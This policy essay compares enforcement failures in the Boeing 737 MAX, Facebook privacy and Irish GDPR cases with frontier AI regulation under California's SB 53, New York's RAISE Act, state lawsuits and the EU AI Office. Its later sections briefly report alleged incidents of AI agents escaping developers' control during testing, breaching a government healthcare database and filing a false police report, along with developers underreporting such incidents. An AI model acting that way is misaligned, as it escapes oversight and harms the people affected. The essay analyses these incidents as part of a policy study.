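In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far. The same month, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The officials who agreed still believed MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the software look unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots.

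Enforcement first failed at detection. The FAA could legally demand any information about MCAS, but it did not know that it needed to ask. The people best placed to tell it depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air had a newly installed sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. They regained control only because a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them which switches to use. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew fought the same fault more than 20 times before the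 aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA then had evidence that nobody could hide. It issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, without naming MCAS, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 false sensor readings triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the total deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

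The FAA knew about the problem between the crashes but failed to act. It expected a fix within months and thought pilots who had read the directive would cope until then, even though much the same assumption about pilots had just proved wrong.

### What the inquiries found and Congress changed

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors the committee found, including production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment and the conflicted position of the employees who represented the FAA. The committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture.

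The charge of capture is serious and came from the staff of one party, but the committee had some evidence for it. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over how well the MAX's rudder cables and another model's fuel tanks were protected. However, the FAA's ignorance of MCAS is better evidence of deception than of capture, because an agency can be misled without choosing to favour anyone. A review by NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA's technical staff would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had fully understood it.

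Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulations were defective. If the committee was right, part of the failure came before detection, because a rule let a manufacturer rely on an untested assumption about human behaviour.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, dealt with most of these problems. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with those employees' work. It must also check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions about critical features.

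Congress has already softened one part of the law. It had given manufacturers two years to finish certifying aircraft with older cockpit warning systems. Boeing missed the deadline for two versions of the MAX, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for some safety improvements. Redesigning the warnings might have created other risks, since airlines would have had to train crews for two kinds of 737 cockpit. But Congress would have found it hard to refuse the country's only manufacturer of large airliners.

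### How the criminal case ended

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. In January 2021 they agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal fine, and $1.77 billion was compensation for Boeing's airline customers. Two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. In May 2024 the Justice Department determined that Boeing had not met its obligations, according to ch-aviation, an aviation news site.

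Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of the terms for choosing an independent monitor. In 2025 the Justice Department, by then under a new administration, offered an agreement without a guilty plea. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

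In 2023, Judge O'Connor suggested that Boeing's crime was the deadliest corporate crime in American history, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crash victims’ families appeal US judge’s decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2025). He thought the new deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). But he dismissed the case in November 2025, because a court cannot block a dismissal merely for disagreeing with the government about the public interest (Michigan Public, 2025).

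The victims' families appealed, but on 31 March 2026 an appeals court ruled that they had no standing to challenge the deal (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Bid to Revive Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Two weeks later they asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets corporate defendants use a loophole to avoid review (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

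The Justice Department defended the deal by saying that Boeing had significantly improved its quality control and anti-fraud programmes and that a jury might not convict, as Fortune (2025) reported before the dismissal. The doubt about a conviction was realistic, because in 2022 a jury had acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged. But a trial would have put the evidence before the public even if Boeing had won, and a conviction could have endangered the company's government contracts. Officials who depend on a company for military aircraft have a reason to avoid that risk, though no public evidence shows that this reason decided the case.

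Boeing lost more from the grounding of the MAX than from the prosecution. American airlines could not carry passengers on the plane for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Penalties work best on companies that know they are taking a risk, and the prospect of such a loss did not deter Boeing, presumably because nobody there expected a crash.

### Decades of safer flying

Flying became much safer while the same system of delegation was in place. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculate that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. American regulators relied on manufacturers' employees throughout. If delegation alone caused disasters, there should have been many more of them.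 A committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes also concluded, in January 2020, that delegation was sound and should continue with improvements.

One reply is that delegation changed. The FAA used to choose most of the engineers who acted for it, and they dealt directly with its staff. Under the newer programme, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. This change may well have made it easier to keep MCAS from the agency. But flying continued to get safer after Boeing joined the programme in 2009. From then until January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person.

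Accident rates also depend on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so they could keep falling even if certification got worse. They are weak evidence that certification worked well, but good evidence that delegation can be part of a very safe system. The MAX case supports the narrower conclusion that delegation becomes dangerous when a manufacturer profits from making a new system look old and the regulator cannot independently detect this. The disclosure duties in the 2020 law suit that problem better than abolishing delegation would have.

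### The Facebook orders

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users, for instance by making public friend lists that people had marked as private. The company settled, and the order that followed in August 2012 was much more specific than most laws. Facebook could not misrepresent how it protected personal information, needed users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings, and had to run a comprehensive privacy programme. An outside firm would assess the programme every two years, and the FTC could demand documents.

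Four months later, according to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page telling users that their friends' apps could collect their data. The apps went on collecting it, even from people who had chosen the strictest settings. In 2014 Facebook said it would stop this, but it let existing apps continue for another year and some developers until 2018. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, adds that Facebook enforced its rules on developers unevenly, letting apps that spent enough on advertising collect excessive data while cutting off those that spent less.

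Facebook's violations also went undetected while the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing its privacy programme. The FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after news reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of users. Chopra warned that private overseers' incentives may not match the public's, since the company they assess pays them.

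In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle privacy charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission. The penalty was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere and equal to 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The new order also required the company to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance regularly. He could face personal penalties for a false certification. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two.

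Both dissenters doubted that the settlement would deter Facebook. Chopra objected that the majority had not analysed how much Facebook gained from breaking the earlier order, and that the settlement gave its executives immunity without documents or sworn testimony to justify it. In his view, the settlement let Facebook decide how much data to collect, provided it kept a paper trail. Rebecca Slaughter, whose dismissal later led to the Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies, wanted to take Facebook to court instead, fearing that the settlement "leaves the American public vulnerable" (Broadband Breakfast, *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law*).

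MIT Technology Review pointed out that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. But the company had already told investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, so the rise may only have reflected relief that the matter was over. The government argued that it was unlikely to win more at trial, and the judge who approved the settlement in 2020 agreed, though a trial might have revealed more about who knew of the violations.

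The law allowed the FTC to seek more than $5 billion from Facebook. The maximum was $42,530 per violation, so about 118,000 violations were enough to reach $5 billion, and more than 185 million people in the United States and Canada used Facebook every day. SB 53 also sets its fines per violation, but a developer that conceals one dangerous test result may commit only one violation, even if that result matters to everybody. Its potential fine would then be far smaller than that of a company that deceives millions of people separately.

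In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to run an effective privacy programme as both orders required, according to the D.C. Circuit (2024). This time an outside evaluator had found "several gaps and weaknesses", according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, so detection seems to have improved. The FTC proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that the weaknesses were gone. Meta sued. A lower court dismissed the challenge, but an appeals court revived it in 2025. In April 2026, almost three years into the dispute, the two sides were still arguing over whether the FTC could proceed at all, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026).

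### Ireland as Europe's lead privacy regulator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives a company that operates across Europe a single lead regulator, in the country where it has its main European office. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Regulators in other countries cannot take over such a case and have to wait for Ireland to send them a draft decision.

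In May 2021, Ireland's data regulator was the lead regulator in 164 cases of European significance, and 98% of them were unresolved. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* reported that it had produced only four draft decisions in three years. Two years later it had finalised only eight decisions in big investigations, according to *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group that wants tougher enforcement.

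The Irish regulator settled 83% of cross-border complaints through what the law calls amicable resolution, in which the company satisfies the person who complained. This often suits someone who only wants a photograph deleted. But it produces no finding that the company broke the law, so the company can go on treating everyone else the same way. ICCL's *5 years* (2023) argues that using amicable resolution for repeat offenders goes against European guidelines.

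Lack of money does not seem to explain the delays. ICCL found that Ireland's budget for data protection had grown to €23 million by 2022, one of the five largest in the EU. Enforcement broke down at the decision to act. A few American multinationals pay a large share of Ireland's corporation tax, which gives the government a motive for leniency. But EU law requires the regulator to be independent of the government, and slow, cautious officials could have produced the same record without any pressure.

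The Data Protection Commission's output has since risen. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it concluded 208 cross-border complaints, up from 145 the year before, and four large-scale inquiries, with 295 staff and a budget of €29.12 million. But new cases of all kinds rose by 45%, to 16,160, and many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and more complicated.

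### When other regulators overruled Ireland

The GDPR has a remedy for a lenient lead regulator. Other national regulators can object to its draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all of them, can impose a decision by a two-thirds majority. The Irish Times (2023) describes one such case, about whether Meta's contract with users could justify personalised advertising. Ireland's draft said it could, but regulators from nine countries objected, and the board told Ireland to replace the draft.

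The Irish Times reported that the board had taken this step in only six of more than 500 cross-border cases. Yet ICCL's *5 years* (2023) calculated that the board had overruled 67% of Ireland's investigation decisions, a figure ICCL corrected from 75%. The two figures are compatible because most of the cross-border cases were small or belonged to other countries. The 67% figure is more relevant to the supervision of large platforms, although it is based on a handful of decisions.

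The board's interventions raised the penalties sharply. In one case, Ireland had proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In another, over Meta's transfers of data to the United States, Ireland had proposed no fine, but the board insisted on one. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, the largest penalty yet under the GDPR. A lead regulator's caution thus mattered less once a case reached the board, but the board could not act on a case until Ireland had produced a draft.

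### How much of the money Ireland has collected

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to its table *Fines*, last updated in April 2026. Meta and its subsidiaries account for about €2.85 billion of the total and have paid €17 million. Smaller organisations mostly pay. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that the regulator had collected €125,000 of its 2025 fines, and the table shows that a Dublin education board paid this amount. The regulator's €530 million fine against TikTok that year is under appeal.

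Under Irish law, the regulator cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection. WhatsApp's fine from August 2021 was still under appeal in April 2026.

An uncollected fine can still deter. Suppose a company expects to pay €225 million in five years, without interest, and could earn 5% a year on the money in the meantime. The fine costs it the equivalent of €176 million today. If it also sees a 30% chance of winning its appeal, the figure falls to about €123 million. (The interest rate and the chance of winning are invented.) In this example, the delay and the chance of a successful appeal together reduce the penalty by almost half, much less than the 99.5% one might infer from the collection figures. If the courts cancel several of the largest fines, companies will have reason to expect much smaller penalties in future.

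In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney became the regulator's third commissioner. She had spent several years lobbying for Meta, first as Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland and then in a senior post at WhatsApp. Moves between a regulator and the companies it regulates are often called the revolving door. A former insider may know which questions to ask, and the other two commissioners can outvote her. But Meta has the most money at stake in the regulator's decisions, and her appointment gives people who already think Ireland is lenient another reason to distrust it.

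Most research on the revolving door concerns people who leave government for industry, and its findings are mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found little sign that lawyers at the US securities regulator had been lenient with companies to get better jobs later. Neither study covers a lobbyist who becomes a regulator. Comparing changes in Ireland's proposed penalties for Meta with changes in those for TikTok will be a better test, because Sweeney has no history of lobbying for TikTok.

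### How AI compares

Aircraft certification and online privacy are famous partly because enforcement failed in them, so they cannot show how often regulators of concentrated industries fail. Two cases also cannot separate the effect of a company's size from the effects of technical complexity, poor management or a badly written rule. To do that, researchers would have to choose a larger group of regulators without knowing their records and compare those that supervise a few large companies with those that supervise many small ones.

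The cases still show that protecting regulators from political dismissal is not enough to produce strong enforcement. FTC commissioners had that protection throughout the Facebook case, and Ireland's regulator has it today. The cases also show that concentration does not always produce unsafe products, since Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners and flying is extremely safe. Four differences between these cases and frontier AI affect how far the lessons apply.

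| | Aircraft | Online privacy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accidents | Yes, and investigators publish the causes | Rarely | Sometimes, but not for a hidden test result |
| Agreed test standards | Detailed, including numerical limits | Mostly general duties | None for catastrophic risk |
| Regulator's expertise | Substantial, but dependent on the manufacturer | Mixed | Small teams, mostly without powers over developers |
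| A second regulator that can overrule the first | No, but other countries can ground an aircraft | Yes in the EU, no for the FTC | No |

Plane crashes are public, and investigators can often recover the flight recorders, so the FAA learned about MCAS within weeks of the first crash. Facebook's users, by contrast, could not see where their data went, and an AI developer can similarly conceal a model's dangerous test results. If the model later causes a disaster, everyone will see it. But aviation became safe by learning from many accidents that each killed a limited number of people, and a regulator cannot rely on that method when the first accident might kill thousands.

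Aviation's numerical standards did not prevent the MAX crashes, but they let investigators find the exact assumption that was wrong. Investigators could not do the same if an AI developer had written its own safety framework in general terms, as SB 53 permits. Without an agreed test, regulators tend to check whether a company has followed a procedure, which was Chopra's complaint about the second Facebook order. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI in companies, also recommends regulation that puts substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. The studies mostly rely on interviews and surveys, so they are better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of which rules work.

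The FAA had experienced engineers and still missed the danger of MCAS. An AI regulator would start with far fewer experts and would have trouble recruiting more. Mukunda contrasts an AI researcher's pay of $1.5 million with a government salary of $150,000. The regulator would probably have to delegate much of the testing to developers or to auditors they pay. It could still adopt the MAX reforms by approving individual testers, punishing managers who pressure them, and requiring developers to disclose any new ability that could be dangerous.

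Regulators elsewhere helped correct both the FAA and Ireland's privacy regulator. China and the EU grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and the European board repeatedly raised fines that the Irish regulator had proposed. No American body has equivalent power over AI. The EU's AI Office, rather than the developer's host country, supervises general-purpose models, so a developer cannot choose a lenient regulator by basing itself in Dublin. But if the AI Office is too lenient, no board of national regulators can overrule it.

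## States, courts and Europe as other enforcers

The president can now fire the head of the FTC, but not California's attorney general, a state judge or an official of the European Commission. If these other enforcers work well, a weak or captured federal agency does much less damage. Between June and November 2026, at least ten states, most with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI while a Republican White House was opposing state regulation of AI. But the suits relied mostly on consumer laws far older than the frontier safety statutes.

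### What California and New York require

Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect the weights of unreleased models and govern their own use of those models. Violating the framework is illegal, but each developer writes its own and can change it if it publishes the new version within 30 days.

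The public sees only part of what the state receives. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) lists three kinds of documents that the law exempts from California's public records act: incident reports, developers' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally, and whistleblower reports. A journalist who suspects that a company reported nothing therefore cannot confirm it through a records request. Employees may be a better source. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against the workers it covers, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and lets whistleblowers who win a case recover legal fees.

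Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). This spares developers from opportunistic private suits, but it also lets one elected official leave the law unenforced. No suit under SB 53 appears to have been filed by early December 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, requires the same kind of framework and transparency reports but divides enforcement. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can enforce some of their duties, while the attorney general can enforce others. The office will also register developers, charge them fees to fund its work, and publish yearly reports on AI safety risks, according to another firm, Fisher Phillips. The fees protect the office from a legislature that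 wants to cut its funding, but they also make it depend on the industry for money, as the Food and Drug Administration does. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, and nobody can enforce it before 1 January 2027.

Both states need people who understand frontier models, but such people are scarce. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is "beefing up" in-house expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. One author of *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

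### State suits under older laws

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026 while investigating the Hugging Face attack. The resulting complaint suggests that a legal demand can uncover more than voluntary disclosure does, but not everything investigators ask for. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But the California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

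OpenAI disputes the state's account of how open the company has been. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has yet tested either side's account.

The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. That is far less than even SB 53's low maximum, but courts can count violations of consumer law by the message or by the customer. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications. If a court counted OpenAI's safety claims in a similar way, the penalty could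 be far larger than any under SB 53. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

A company can reduce its exposure to laws against deception by promising less. For example, a developer that never claims to monitor its tests cannot mislead anyone about monitoring them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which gives enforcers statements to hold them to. Disclosure requirements and laws against deception may therefore work better together than alone.

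On 14 October, eight other states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and notes that only Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat. Most of their allegations concern harm to children and bad medical or legal advice, but Arizona also alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure the environments where it tested its agents. The states want penalties, data deletion, and injunctions that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. By suing separately in their own courts, they can put their cases to local juries.

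These suits count against a simple version of the claim that concentrated political power stops enforcement. Republican attorneys general sued one of the country's most valuable companies even though they had reason to avoid embarrassing the White House. On the same day, the FTC also reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards. However, a president can order the FTC to drop such an inquiry but has no such authority over a state like Iowa.

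Having many enforcers also makes it more likely that at least one will act. If each of eight attorneys general independently had a 20% chance of pursuing a particular breach (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because they tend to act on the same information. Zweifel-Keegan observes that the October suits drew on the same limited evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. If no one outside the company learns of a dangerous test result, having more attorneys general does not make action on it more likely.

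### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace state regulation of AI with a light national framework. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

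An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorised to make it. The Justice Department therefore has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest in August 2026 supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of people. A statement of interest lets the government give the judge its view without becoming a party to the case.

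*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes another federal effort, a July proposal that singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which the state had already repealed. Neither the Minnesota law nor the Colorado one deals with catastrophic risk, and SB 53 remains in force.

Companies and the federal government have two main constitutional arguments against state laws like SB 53. The first is that a state may not burden interstate commerce too heavily. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let stand California's ban on selling meat from tightly confined pigs, despite producers' objection that the ban forced farmers in other states to rebuild their barns. The second is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X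 Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that requiring a safety framework compels speech in a similar way. The state would reply that test results are facts about a product, unlike a company's opinions about hate speech. The state has the stronger argument on test results, but parts of a safety framework, such as how much risk the company considers acceptable, are closer to opinion.

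Only Congress can remove state rules quickly and completely. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft revived the idea in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. SB 53 would probably fall under that ban. The October suits would be safer because consumer law applies to every business, although a judge who halted a developer's tests might be accused of regulating model development indirectly.

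More recent federal proposals would leave states more power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major ones that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

The Justice Department has also become an enforcer. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department created a separate task force in November 2026 to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. The task force may pursue misuse vigorously, but it will have little independence because it is the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

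### The argument over fifty rulebooks

AI companies reasonably argue that a product used everywhere should not have to satisfy fifty state legislatures. If one state required a developer to publish the details of a dangerous ability and another prohibited it, the company could not obey both. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) reports that even Governor Gavin Newsom, in the message that accompanied SB 53, accepted that California would need to align its law with any national standard at least as strong as its own, so that businesses would not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements".

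California, New York and Illinois have so far adopted similar frontier AI laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Where the laws differ, a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, reporting an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's ordinary deadline of 15 days. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to take this approach wherever they are based, which would make the three state laws close to a national standard.

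The cost argument is weaker for these laws than for AI laws in general. Suppose every state had its own frontier law and each cost a developer $2 million a year (another invented figure). The total of $100 million would ruin many start-ups, but the revenue thresholds exempt them from the main duties. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn that much in about 13 hours. Laws on hiring software or medical chatbots also cover much smaller companies, for which the industry's complaint is far more persuasive.

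State officials say they can adapt faster than Congress, which they say has a poor record of acting. Bonta made the first point in letters opposing the ten-year ban, according to the California Attorney General's Office, and joined 23 other attorneys general in December 2025 to oppose preemption through the Federal Communications Commission. But in September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta's objection is to giving Congress exclusive authority. A federal minimum that let states go further would meet most of the attorneys general's concerns but would not give companies the single set of rules they want.

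New York's law offers a partial compromise by letting its new office accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, so a developer might need to file only one report. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) is unsure whether such options would protect a state law from a federal challenge.

### What private lawsuits can do

Someone harmed by an AI product can sue without an official's permission, so private lawsuits don't depend on who controls the FTC. If the court doesn't dismiss the case early, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal emails and test results and question executives under oath. The court can then award damages that increase with the harm.

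But the process has to start with something the plaintiff already knows. A court will not let lawyers search a developer's files merely because the developer might have hidden a bad test result. Companies can also ask the court to keep documents confidential, and most cases settle before trial. A family may reasonably prefer a private settlement to years of litigation, but other customers and regulators then learn little from the evidence.

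Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose criminals would have broken into 20 hospitals in a year anyway, and a poorly guarded AI model raises the number to 30. The model caused ten of the break-ins, but without other evidence, each hospital can show only a one-in-three chance that its own was among them, so all 30 could lose in court. Records can solve this problem in individual cases. A chatbot, for example, leaves a transcript, which is better evidence than victims of pollution or a dangerous drug usually have.

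Courts are least useful for disasters that have not happened. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five of the leading AI companies in a California court to try to halt further development before a disaster happens, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on recent incidents as signs of worse to come. In one, an AI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database. In another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

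The groups have chosen California's Unfair Competition Law, which limits who may sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that a violation cost them money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice it objects to. The groups may therefore be able to sue, but they would still have to persuade a judge to stop several companies' work because of harm that most experts consider possible but not certain. Judges are usually reluctant to make decisions of that size.

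### The suits against Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and had failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. The suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also named Google, which had hired the company's founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed its technology.

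The companies argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the claims go ahead, including those that treated the app as a defective product. Other families sued too. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits helped to change a product that no federal AI law covered, though they may not have been the only cause, since regulators and legislators were also pressing the company at the time.

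In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed on undisclosed terms to settle lawsuits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. They settled before any jury had decided whether the chatbot caused a death or any appeals court had decided whether a chatbot is a product, so the next family to sue a chatbot company will have to argue both points again.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). A bankruptcy filing generally suspends lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims usually have to wait until secured lenders are paid. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which the court must still approve. Buyers in such sales can often take a business free of most earlier claims against it. Character.AI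 says the service will keep running.

State officials also helped here. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. The company says the buyer will receive the data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because it can lose no more than its assets. If Character.AI, which was worth $32 million, had faced $500 million in claims, it could have paid about 6% of them. The largest developers have far more money, but the possible losses are also far larger. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay for a disaster that just met SB 53's threshold of $1 billion. It could cover only 13% of a $1 trillion disaster, and its shares would presumably be worth much less by then.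 Damages are therefore a reasonable deterrent to ordinary harms by a rich company, but a poor deterrent to catastrophes.

### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers before anyone is harmed. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

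Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, so it does not have to rely solely on what the company reports. The office must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the procedure has so many steps that a fine in the first four months was very unlikely. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

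Two limits may matter more than the slow start. The Act mainly governs models that a company offers in Europe, so its requirements are less clear while a developer is still testing a model in California. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The AI Office is also small for its task. The Commission said the Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, and they also handled research funding and the rest of the AI Act.

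The EU has meanwhile delayed other parts of the law. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The duties for most of these systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The omnibus leaves in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which were already in force. The delay hurts people whom a hiring program rejects unfairly much more than it affects the reporting of a dangerous frontier model.

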